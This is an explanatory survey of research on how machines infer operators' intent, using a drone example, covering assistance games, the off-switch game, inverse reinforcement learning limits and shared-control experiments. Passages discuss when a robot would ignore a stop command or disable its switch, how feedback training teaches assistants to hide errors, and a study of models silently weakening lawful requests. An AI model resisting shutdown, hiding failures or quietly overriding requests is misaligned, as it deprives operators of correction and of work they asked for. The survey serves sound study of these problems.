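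Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, used a shortcut for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. Hindsight optimization assumes that the uncertainty about the goal will vanish after the next step. The software can then work out, for each goal separately, the cost of taking an action now and heading for that goal as efficiently as possible afterward. It averages these costs using the current probabilities:

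expected cost of an action = sum over goals of P(goal) × cost of that action, then the best route to that goal

Suppose the drone has taken off from a hill. North is four steps ahead and three to the left, Bridge is four ahead and three to the right, and the drone can't move diagonally. The software estimates a 60% chance that the operator wants Bridge and a 40% chance that the operator wants North. After a step forward, six steps remain to either place. After a step right, six remain to Bridge but eight to North, for a weighted average of 6.8. The drone therefore flies forward, and it would do the same if the goals were equally likely.

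Javdani and colleagues contrast this with the usual method at the time, predict-then-blend, which picks the most likely goal and helps more as its confidence rises. When the goals are equally likely, such a system may give no help, even if one action would serve every likely goal. Once the drone is directly between North and Bridge, no move helps with both, and hindsight optimization must also rely on which goal is more likely. In the robot-arm version, its help then grows in proportion to its confidence.

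The same assumption explains why the method never asks. Suppose the drone carries one life raft, which it must drop at North or Bridge. The right drop earns 10 points, the wrong one loses 20, and each step of hovering loses 1. The shortcut assumes the goal will be certain after one step, so it values hovering at 10 − 1 = 9 points, whatever the current odds. Asking a question also takes one step and loses another 2 points, so its value is 7. Asking always scores lower than hovering because the shortcut assumes the drone will learn the goal without asking.

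If the operator then goes silent, the sum is the same at every step, so the drone hovers until its battery runs low, without dropping the raft or asking where to drop it. Javdani and colleagues had reason to accept this limitation, because someone holding a joystick constantly provides new evidence and may find questions annoying. It is much less safe to assume constant new evidence from an operator who looks at her drone once every eight minutes, or whose radio the enemy is jamming.

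Javdani and colleagues update the probabilities using only the person's joystick input, to avoid a feedback loop. If the software treated the arm's whole path as evidence, it would count movements it made itself and raise the probability of whichever goal it already rated most likely.

### Assistance games

So far the operator has acted as if the machine weren't learning from her. In practice she may change her behavior to help it learn. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modeled this as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now often call an assistance game. Formally it consists of:

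- a set S of states of the world
- a set of actions for the human, A_H, and another for the robot, A_R
- a rule T giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set Θ of possible preferences, of which the human's actual preferences, θ, are one
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which scores each step according to θ
- a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ
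- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards

Both players see the state and each other's actions, and both know P₀, but only the human knows θ. Both receive the same reward, and the best pair of strategies maximizes the expected discounted sum of that reward. The robot's objective, fixed from the start, is to maximize the human's reward. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her coffee rather than try to get coffee for itself.

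Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a small factory to show why a human would teach a robot. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that assumes she chose what was best for herself would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the game's solution, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip's value is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

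The paper also simulates a person steering a robot around a grid with several rewarding areas. A demonstrator that acted only for its own reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others. A demonstrator that chose its route partly to inform the robot visited more of them. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot did better after the informative route. It learned best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise. If it assumed too much, it learned nothing. If it assumed none, so many reward functions predicted the same route that the demonstrator could not distinguish them.

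To act optimally, the robot needs only the current state and its posterior over θ, not the full history. The solution assumes that the two players have coordinated their strategies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". It also assumes that the human's preferences stay fixed for the whole game. The basic model doesn't cover an operator who changes her mind or is too busy to teach.

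### The off switch

A robot in an assistance game has its own reason to let the operator overrule it, since her decision gives it information about the reward they share. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) isolates this reason in a game where the robot and the operator each make one decision. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the operator to either allow it or switch the robot off.

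Let U be the action's value to her, which she knows and the robot doesn't. A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The robot's incentive to defer is then

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's probabilities. The first term is the value of letting her decide, because she replaces every bad outcome with zero. The second is the best the robot can do alone. Δ is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad.

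In the three-goal example, flying to Bridge without asking is worth −1.3 and switching off is worth 0. Proposing the flight and letting her stop it is worth 0.623 × 10 = 6.2, if waiting for her carries no penalty.

This depends on her choosing well. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from her decision and gain nothing by waiting for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. The more confident the machine is, the fewer operator mistakes it takes to make deferring worse than deciding alone. The last column below shows how often she could make the wrong decision, in either direction, before the drone did better without her.

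| Probability that the flight is right | Value of deciding alone | Value of deferring to a perfect operator | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.623 | 0 | 6.2 | 45% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

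Δ = σ² × (average sensitivity of her choice to U) − |μ| × (probability that she overrides the robot's best guess)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the operator's decisions track the action's real value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if her overrides were random. The robot has less incentive to defer when the operator is under stress or an enemy can forge a stop command, because the commands it receives are then less sensitive to U.

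One objection is that the machine may be confident and wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the robot's uncertainty as a draw by Nature from a probability distribution that both players know. A real robot's probabilities come from a designer's model, which may leave out the true goal, as the three-goal list left out the stranded family. If the operator is steering toward that family, enough nudges to the right could still raise the probability of Bridge to 99.9%. If her assumed error rate is also above one in 500 decisions, the calculation favors ignoring her stop command when she most needs it.

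A machine that has learned what its operator wants has little reason to defer to her, but she can't easily tell it from one that is merely confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make designers responsible for representing a system's uncertainty accurately. An overconfident system is hard to correct, and an underconfident one is ineffective.

A designer might, for example, permanently reserve some probability for "none of the goals on the list". With 5% reserved, the probability of Bridge could never exceed 95%, and the drone would tolerate an operator who was wrong up to 9.5% of the time. With 10% reserved, Bridge could never reach 93%, the level at which acting beats asking a two-point question, so the drone would ask before every flight. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more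 willing to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell more sharply when it had more actions to choose from.

Another reply is to make the machine obey the switch whatever it estimates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss a 2015 proposal by Soares and colleagues to adjust a machine's reward so that it is indifferent to shutdown. An indifferent machine has no reason to disable its switch or to protect it. A cut-out that the software can't access is simpler, and is sensible on a drone whatever its software calculates.

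The game also treats proposing an action and leaving the switch alone as one choice, though in practice they have different drawbacks. A drone that is 95% sure of Bridge may reasonably set off without asking, while still obeying a stop command on the way. This gives the operator most of the protection with few drawbacks, provided that she is watching and the first few seconds of the flight can't do serious harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the switch is the robot's only source of information about U in the model. A robot with other sources might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

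### How far to go beyond the instruction

All these methods need a target, and researchers disagree about what it should be. Suppose the operator types "photograph the north levee", and on the way there the drone's camera shows a family on a roof.

A literally obedient drone photographs the north levee. One that acts on inferred intent might work out that she wants to know where the water will break through, and extend the survey to a crack past the end of the levee. One that acts on predicted approval considers how she would react to each possible action if she were watching. She would probably approve of a short detour to record the family's position, but not of an improvised landing. A drone that pursues her values might conclude that she cares more about saving lives than about the levee, abandon the survey and search the other roofs. She may have those values and still be furious, because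 a rescue team is already on its way and nobody else is checking the levee.

Few people defend literal obedience as a complete answer, since people often misstate what they want. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

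Approval-based proposals try to combine the safety of human control with the speed of autonomy. The machine predicts what the operator would have decided, without involving her. The prediction covers methods as well as goals, so it comes close to authorization, which is what she has actually permitted. But the prediction can still be wrong, and her approval depends on what she knows. She might approve a low pass over a town because she can't see a power line there, so the designer has to choose whether the machine should predict what she would decide with or without knowing about the line.

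The main practical dispute is between instruction-following with checks and value learning. An instruction-following system works out what the operator means by her words, tells her its plan when the stakes are high or it is in doubt, and stops when she says so. Its supporters argue that nobody has to specify human values precisely before switching it on, because the operator can find and correct its mistakes as she goes if it understands her roughly and answers honestly. It also suits the market, because most people who pay for software want it to do what they ask. But the operator has to notice problems, answer questions and give sensible orders, and the system will serve a foolish or malicious operator as readily as a wise one.

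Value learning looks better in situations that instructions don't cover. A drone that has lost its radio link can't ask its operator what to do, and no list of orders covers everything it might meet. A system that understands why the operator cares about the levee can improvise, as a good subordinate does under mission command. It could also avoid harm that she would regret but forgot to rule out. But values are harder to infer than the meaning of a sentence, and a mistake about them affects every decision the system makes.

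Both approaches lead to much the same behavior while the system is unsure and the operator can answer, since the system would ask her. They differ when the system is confident and she disagrees. An instruction-following system can object, but then it complies. A value learner treats her disagreement only as more evidence, and the off-switch calculation shows how little that evidence may affect its decision. This is a strong reason to prefer instruction-following wherever the operator is reachable, and to settle in advance what the system may do when she isn't.

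Language models already go beyond their instructions without saying so. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 clear and lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often they weakened or changed the request without flagging it. Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 42.8% of the requests and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. A model could have passed by writing what the user asked for and listing its doubts separately, so these were failures to check with the user. The wide gap between models suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce this behavior.

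### OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it on October 29, 2026, and made faithfulness to human intent the first of five values. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

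The Spec thus treats an instruction as one piece of evidence about what someone wants. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a new subsection on how a model should use conversations and memories to understand people's intentions. But the instruction still carries special weight. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the rules in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of a request, and should not let context override the request's details. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the likely meanings if it can, much as the drone flew forward when that served both goals. If the user might not endorse the request on reflection, the model should check.

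The Spec rejects both extremes in the dispute. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a purely literal model fails in cases nobody anticipated, and that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat that prediction as the user's decision. The Spec also directly requires the model to support correction and shutdown, rather than relying on the model's uncertainty to produce that behavior.

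Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about the difficult cases.

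## Theory: what behavior cannot reveal

Many reward functions fit the same behavior. The simplest, given in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assigns zero reward to everything. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to construct one that fits anyone's behavior perfectly, by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it.

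In the three-goal example with β = 1, an operator who wants the drone at Bridge nudges the stick right 88% of the time. The recipe produces a function that gives −0.13 points for a nudge right and −2.13 for a nudge left, and it predicts exactly how often she nudges each way. But the function scores only the stick movements, not whether the drone reaches Bridge. If a technician reversed the controls, the operator would start nudging left, but the function would still give a higher score to nudging right.

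Other ambiguities are harmless as long as nothing changes. Suppose a reward function adds a point for every step toward Bridge and subtracts one for every step away. Without discounting, these extras add up to the starting distance on any route from the takeoff point to Bridge, so they can't affect which route is best. In general, a designer can attach a score Φ to every place and add

γ × Φ(next place) − Φ(current place)

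to the reward for each move without changing the behavior it predicts, where γ is the discount factor. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behavior in one environment determines the reward only up to an adjustment of this kind. Functions that agree in one environment can still predict different behavior in another, so watching the same person in several environments narrows the choice.

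### Separating goals from mistakes

So far we have assumed that the software knows how the operator's goals lead to her actions, even if it doesn't know the goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes her biases and lapses. The software has to infer both from what she does. They proved that any reward function fits any behavior, given the right planner.

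Suppose the operator always flies to Bridge. At least four explanations predict this equally well:

| How she chooses | What she wants | What the drone should do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Rationally | The drone at Bridge | Fly to Bridge |
| Perfectly anti-rationally, always taking the worst action for her goal | The drone anywhere but Bridge | Stay away from Bridge |
| The same way whatever her goal is | Nothing, since her reward is zero everywhere | Anything |
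| One step at a time | To push the stick exactly as she does | Leave the stick to her |

Most of these explanations are absurd, but Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't rule all of them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the operator's behavior, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior itself. A programmer could turn that shortest program into a description of the indifferent operator by setting the reward to zero and adding a line that makes the program ignore it. The resulting program is barely longer than the minimum. The anti-rational operator is the true explanation with two signs flipped, so it is about as simple.

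The true explanation of a shopper's behavior is probably longer than the one that treats her as indifferent, because it has to record which parts of her behavior are mistakes. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, can change how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true explanation has to include the size of each such bias, which a list of her purchases can leave out. Preferring simpler explanations therefore tends to favor a wrong one.

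Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are simple in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that the true explanation is complex, and support this with arguments like the one about chocolate. They also consider measures of simplicity that account for running time, but these don't solve the problem.

More flights don't help either, because the theorem already assumes that the software knows what she would do in every situation. In physics this ambiguity would hardly matter, because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful for prediction. But a drone has to act on its operator's goals, and the rational and anti-rational explanations call for opposite flights.

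### How far modest assumptions go

People infer one another's goals every day, and they often agree about who is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will let machines infer people's goals too.

One modest assumption is that the operator takes the best action more often than any other, which rules out both the anti-rational operator and the indifferent one. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that with unlimited observations, this assumption is enough for software using the noisy-choice formula to find the best behavior, even if the operator's mistakes follow a quite different pattern from the one in the formula.

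Assuming that the operator's best action is always her most common one is of limited help, because the software could then find that action by counting, without inferring any rewards. A reward function would be more useful with a drone that handles differently, but the guarantee no longer holds there. The assumption also tends to fail when the operator most needs help. In the gem puzzle, a player who doesn't think far enough ahead will usually open the wrong door, so her most common action is a mistake.

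Researchers can also watch people do tasks whose goals are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a model on such tasks to infer rewards directly from behavior, without a handwritten model of human error. This distinguishes the rational operator from the anti-rational one, because an anti-rational operator whose known goal was Bridge would fly away from it. The method assumes that people adopt the goals researchers give them. It also assumes that they make the same kinds of mistakes on a mission as in training, which is doubtful in a flood.

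The evidence on learning how people err is mixed. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried it in 2019 and ran into significant practical difficulties. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which a wrong model of the person caused large errors in the inferred reward and a better model reduced them.

A more cautious method allows a range of answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) models people who, like busy operators, give each choice only as much attention as seems worthwhile. It compares choices across several environments using a set of linear inequalities, which hold exactly when some combination of goals and attention costs explains all the choices. The method gives a set of possible goals if the inequalities hold, but if they fail, the model of the person is wrong.

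A range of reward functions may be enough for the drone to act on. If every function in the range favors flying to Bridge, the drone can go there without knowing which one is right. Similarly, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2021 finding that some predictions about behavior in new conditions are reliable even when the data can't fully determine a person's rewards and beliefs.

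### Harmless and harmful errors

No formula describes a real operator exactly, so a designer needs to know which errors spoil the inference. Skalse and Abate's theorems give the following answers for software that has unlimited observations:

| Error in the software's model of the operator | Effect on the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| β is too high or too low by the same factor everywhere | It still ranks every possible way of behaving correctly |
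| β varies with the situation, but the best action remains her most common one | It still identifies the best behavior, but may misrank the rest |
| The software assumes she never makes mistakes, and she does | No guarantee |
| The software is wrong about how much she discounts the future | No guarantee |
| The software is wrong about how actions change the world, such as how the drone responds to its controls | No guarantee |

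A wrong β mattered in the three-goal example because the software had only one nudge to weigh against its prior. With unlimited observations, the prior stops mattering, and a wrong β only multiplies all the rewards by a constant. That can still distort decisions about when to ask a question. Software that infers rewards at twice their true size will underestimate a two-point penalty for asking relative to those rewards, and will ask too often.

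A wrong assumption about discounting can lead software to choose the opposite of what the operator wants. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 10% chance each minute that jamming will end the flight, so she discounts a photograph by 10% for every minute it takes to reach the site. If she is equally willing to send the drone to a site one minute away or a site ten minutes away, the far site must be worth about 2.6 times as much to her. Software that assumes a 1% chance of jamming will infer that it is worth only 1.1 times as much. If she later has a faster drone and time to photograph either the far site or two sites like the near one, the software will choose the two sites even though she would prefer the far one.

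That error was large, but Skalse and Abate proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that a small one can also do serious damage. In 2022 they had presumed it would do little. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from zero to one, where zero means that both rank all behavior the same way. Any error about discounting or about how the machine moves, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5, at which the inferred function is almost unrelated to the true one.

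The cause is the supposedly harmless adjustment with Φ. Suppose a reward function gives 990 points when the drone enters a zone and deducts 1,000 when it leaves on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the visit is worth 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0 points, so we can't tell from the operator's behavior whether her reward function includes these points and deductions. With a discount factor of 0.98, the same visit is worth 10 points, as much as a correct flight in the earlier examples.

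These are worst cases, and software limited to a few plausible features, such as minutes flown and houses overflown, won't infer rewards like that. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidates might avoid the problem, provided the true reward function is still among them. Their measure also doesn't account for how strongly the operator cares, so mistaking a faint preference for its opposite counts as a large error even though it does her little harm. The theorems are a good reason to check an inferred reward function before using it somewhere new, but they don't show that errors are usually this bad.

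### A preference or a false belief

Two people can want opposite things and behave identically without either being anti-rational. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house that loses only if Bob holds the last two tens, and she calls, which ends the hand. Calling is rational if she wants the money and has judged from the cards that she is probably ahead. It is also rational if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and has judged from his confident play that he has the tens.

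The same thing can happen with a drone operator who always steers around a certain valley. Perhaps families are sheltering there and she doesn't want to frighten them, or perhaps she believes the valley has air defenses, which it doesn't. Suppose the detour costs 4 points of time. If she wants to spare the families, flying over them costs 10 points. If she fears the air defenses, she expects a 50% chance of losing a drone worth 20 points, which also comes to 10. With β = 1, the two explanations compare as follows:

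| | She wants to avoid the valley | She wrongly believes it is defended |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a detour with the old map | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Chance of a detour once she has a corrected map | 99.8% | 1.8% |
| What the drone should do | Go around | Fly across |

Before she has the corrected map, no number of detours changes the prior odds between a preference and a false belief. Once she has it, a single flight is nearly decisive, provided she has read the correction and trusts it. Another detour multiplies the odds of a preference by about 55, and a flight across the valley multiplies the odds of a false belief by about 400.

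Now suppose the drone has the corrected map and she doesn't. Crossing gains 4 points if she is mistaken and loses 6 if she isn't, so it beats the detour only when the probability that she is mistaken exceeds 60%. If telling her about the map takes attention worth 1 point, telling her is the best choice whenever that probability is between 25% and 83%. The drone should therefore silently correct for her supposed error only when it is more than 83% sure that she is mistaken.

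The error may also be in the drone's map. She may have heard on the radio that a missile battery arrived overnight, in which case her detour is evidence about the valley as well as about her. Software that treats its map as certain can only interpret the detour as a preference or a mistake. If it infers a preference, it may keep avoiding the valley long after the battery has left, and if it infers a mistake, it may lose the drone. Telling her without qualification that the valley is clear could even persuade her to fly across it. The message should therefore give the source and age of the drone's information and ask whether she knows something newer.

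Software can represent all this by inferring goals and beliefs together, as *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes. In simplified form:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(belief) × P(first action | goal, belief) × P(second action | goal, belief) × …

The formula allows both explanations of the detour, but observing detours can't show which one is correct. The 2024 work then simplifies the calculation by assuming that the observed person knows the environment perfectly, which would rule out the false belief from the start.

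### False beliefs about how the machine moves

Operators can also be wrong about the machine. Suppose someone thinks her drone stops within 5 meters when she releases the stick, but it needs 20. She releases the stick 5 meters before a crack in the levee, and the drone stops 15 meters past it. Software that assumes she knows how the drone handles will infer that she wanted to look at the spot beyond the crack.

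*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method for inferring what a person wants when she misunderstands how a machine responds to her controls. The software first records her doing tasks with known goals and finds the mistaken belief about the machine that would make her actions sensible. On a new task, it uses that belief to infer where she is trying to go next, then chooses the control input that will actually take her there.

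The method needs several training tasks. With only one, any behavior could be explained by an operator who thinks every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the outcomes she imagines to ones the real machine could produce. In principle the method can work without knowing the goals of the training tasks, but they found that this usually made it too difficult to learn her beliefs about the machine correctly. The method also assumes that those beliefs don't change, so it is better suited to someone who has practiced and still finds the controls unintuitive than to a beginner who is learning quickly.

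Twelve people tested the software on Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. With its help, they landed successfully more often and crashed less. According to Reddy (2022), in *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, their actions were best explained by a belief that the game was slower than it really was. This is encouraging for work under time pressure, because noise alone would not explain why people consistently act as if they had more time than they do.

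The thesis also describes a way to correct the operator's understanding of the situation without changing her controls. In another Lunar Lander experiment, the software exaggerated the spacecraft's tilt on the display by an amount suited to each player, which helped players keep the craft more level. An operator might not agree to this, and she may need to know the true tilt for another decision.

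### Feedback from people who saw only part of what happened

Many AI systems learn what people want through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two attempts at a task and training makes attempts like the preferred one more likely. If people see everything that happened and choose according to the noisy-choice formula, enough comparisons determine the best behavior. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when people see only part of what happened.

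In the paper's main example, a software assistant tries and fails to install some programs. It can leave the error message on the screen or redirect it to where the user won't see it. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the user, a hidden one −6 because it is harder to repair, and a success 0. When she sees no error, she thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that nothing went wrong, which averages −0.6. With β = 1, she will prefer the clean screen left by a hidden failure to a visible error about 99% of the time, and training will teach the assistant to hide errors. She would have to suspect a hidden failure more than 83% of the time before training favored leaving the error visible.

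Lang and colleagues describe two opposite faults: deceptive inflation, which is making results look better than they are, and overjustification, which is spending effort to reassure someone who would otherwise underestimate the work. An overjustifying assistant might fill the screen with unnecessary logs, or a drone might interrupt its survey to send status reports so that its operator doesn't think it is idle. They proved that if training optimizes how good the work looks and so misses the best behavior, the resulting system must show at least one of these faults. The proof covers cases where the same events always look the same to the person, and it doesn't require the system to intend to deceive.

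One remedy is to account for what the person could see when modeling her choices. This removes the problem entirely in some situations, but in others several very different reward functions still fit her feedback, and picking the wrong one can do unlimited damage. Small experiments by Lang and colleagues showed that the remedy can help, but using it requires knowing what she believes about the parts she didn't see. If an operator looks at her drone every eight minutes, the system has to model what she believes happens during the seven or so minutes when she isn't looking.

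### Preferences that the machine can change

The pictures a drone sends its operator can also change what she wants. An operator who asked for a full survey may come to prefer close inspection if the drone sends her mostly dramatic pictures of cracks. Software that updates on her latest signals will detect the change, but it can't determine whether new facts or its own choice of pictures caused it unless it keeps a record of what it showed her.

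In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked whose preferences a machine should serve when it can influence those preferences. Their model adds the person's state of mind to the usual states and actions, and gives each state of mind its own reward function. They compared eight rules for choosing which preferences to serve and found a fault in every one.

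| Whose judgment counts | Fault |
|---|---|
| Her current self, at each moment | The machine gains by making her easier to please |
| Her final self | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation that works counts as success |
| Her initial self | The machine may hold her to wishes she has outgrown, or make her miserable by her later standards |
| The self she would have become without the machine | The machine can't help her improve on that path, and may still push her off it |
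| Her current self, but the machine must not alter how her preferences develop | Doing nothing is often the only option |
| Her current self, with the machine looking only one step ahead | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the machine is less capable |
| One self that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and serving that self may still change her into another |
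| Every self she could become, each of whom must prefer the result to having no machine | One dissenting self can block everything |

In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates this at first and rates it −100, but once converted, he rates each further exposure +100. Under the current-self rule, the system converts him because his ratings sum to zero after two steps and are positive after three. Under the initial-self rule, it leaves him alone. But if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system started, the initial-self rule would lead it to keep him one and pull him back whenever he began to doubt.

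In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that serves his initial self will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

Few people would approve of what happens to Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe an influence that looks desirable, such as teaching a student a subject they dislike at first and are later glad to have learned. The two cases are mathematically identical, so someone has to decide which influences are acceptable. The examples are deliberately simple, and the machine in them is given all the possible reward functions, which real software would have to infer.

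Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it. The last rule in the table is the safest, and it may allow the drone to do more on a short mission than it would in Bob's case. It would probably let the drone come home before the battery dies, since losing the drone helps neither an operator who wants coverage nor one who wants close inspection. It probably wouldn't let the drone give up coverage to inspect one crack, so the drone would have to leave that choice to the operator.

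## Experiments with one operator and one machine

Much of the evidence on how well a machine can infer a real operator's intent comes from joystick-controlled robot arms. An assistive arm can typically move along three axes and rotate about three, but its joystick controls only two or three of these six motions at a time. The operator presses a button to switch to another set, called a control mode, so even picking up a cup takes many small commands. Under shared control, software infers which object the operator wants and adds its own movements to the operator's.

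### Blending commands by confidence

In 2013, Dragan and Srinivasa proposed what became the usual way of combining the two:

arm's movement = (1 − α) × operator's command + α × software's command

The blending factor α is the software's share of control, which grows with its confidence about the goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) tested a version in which confidence depends only on distance. Confidence is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the nearest target and D is a cut-off. If D is one meter and the nearest target is a cup 40 centimeters from the arm, confidence that the operator wants the cup is 60%, regardless of the commands that moved the arm there.

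In *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, Jain and Argall (2018) based confidence on probabilities instead. Their software starts helping when the likeliest goal is 30 percentage points ahead of the next one. Its share of control reaches a maximum of 70% when the lead passes 90 points. In the three-goal drone example with β = 1, one nudge put Bridge 38 points ahead of South, so the software would have just started helping. With β = 0.25, North led Bridge by about one point, so the operator would have kept full control.

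With a 70% share of control, the software can overrule her. Suppose she wants a bowl, the software's confidence that she wants a cup is near 100%, and each commands 10 centimeters per second in opposite directions. The arm's velocity toward the bowl is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 centimeters per second, so it keeps moving toward the cup even when she pushes the stick all the way over. If the software's confidence depends on distance, it rises as the arm nears the cup. If it depends on her commands, her resistance gradually returns control to her, but she has lost time and may have knocked the cup over.

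Jain and Argall warn that help toward the wrong goal could be worse than no help, although they didn't measure the harm directly. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) describes users who "fight" such assistance and end up with more work. It adds that designers struggle to keep the software from being too timid or too aggressive.

*BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for correcting a robot while it learns a task, gives the operator more control when she pushes harder, when her direction differs from the robot's, or when the robot is unsure what to do. Control shifts gradually so that she has time to react.

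A high probability can also be misleading when none of the listed goals is right. Suppose three goals start out equally likely, and the operator's movements would have a probability of 2% if she wanted the first and 0.1% if she wanted either of the others. The first goal then has a posterior probability of 91%, even though it explains her movements badly. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) proposes basing the software's share of control on how well the best goal explains her movements, measured by estimating β separately for each goal. If her movements look erratic even under the best goal, the software leaves her more control.

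### Faster help that people didn't always prefer

Hindsight optimization helps from the start by choosing movements that suit all the likely goals. Javdani and colleagues compared it with blending in two experiments with robot arms.

In the first, ten people with robotics experience used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with blending and once with hindsight optimization. With hindsight optimization they were significantly faster and moved the joysticks less. They noticed that they were faster, but felt significantly less in control. One participant, who admitted to working a little faster, wrote, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". On a scale from 1 (preferring blending) to 7 (preferring hindsight optimization), the average was 2.9, so the group leaned towards blending. With so few people this could be chance, but the experimenters had expected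 the opposite.

People who preferred blending often pushed against the assistance. In one recorded example, the user would have pushed against it even if the software had known the correct object, so the disagreement was about how to reach the object. Some who preferred hindsight optimization had changed how they worked, letting the arm do most of the moving and pushing only to show which object they wanted.

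The second experiment was harder. The participants had to position a fork above one of three bites of food, using a two-axis joystick with three control modes. The analysis covered 22 people, who made five attempts with each of four methods:

| Method | Speed and success | What participants thought |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Slower and less successful than hindsight optimization | Felt most in control |
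| Blending | No significant improvement on direct control in speed or success | Ranked last on average |
| Hindsight optimization | Highest average success rate, and faster than direct control or blending | Liked and ranked significantly above blending |
| Full autonomy | Fastest | Felt least in control |

Blending did badly because the software wasn't confident about the goal 69% of the time. The hard part came at the start, when participants had to turn the fork to point downward, but blending helped only once the fork was nearly in place. All three bites needed the same rotation, so hindsight optimization could help with it before identifying which bite the person wanted. Eight of the 22 participants never had to switch control modes with that method.

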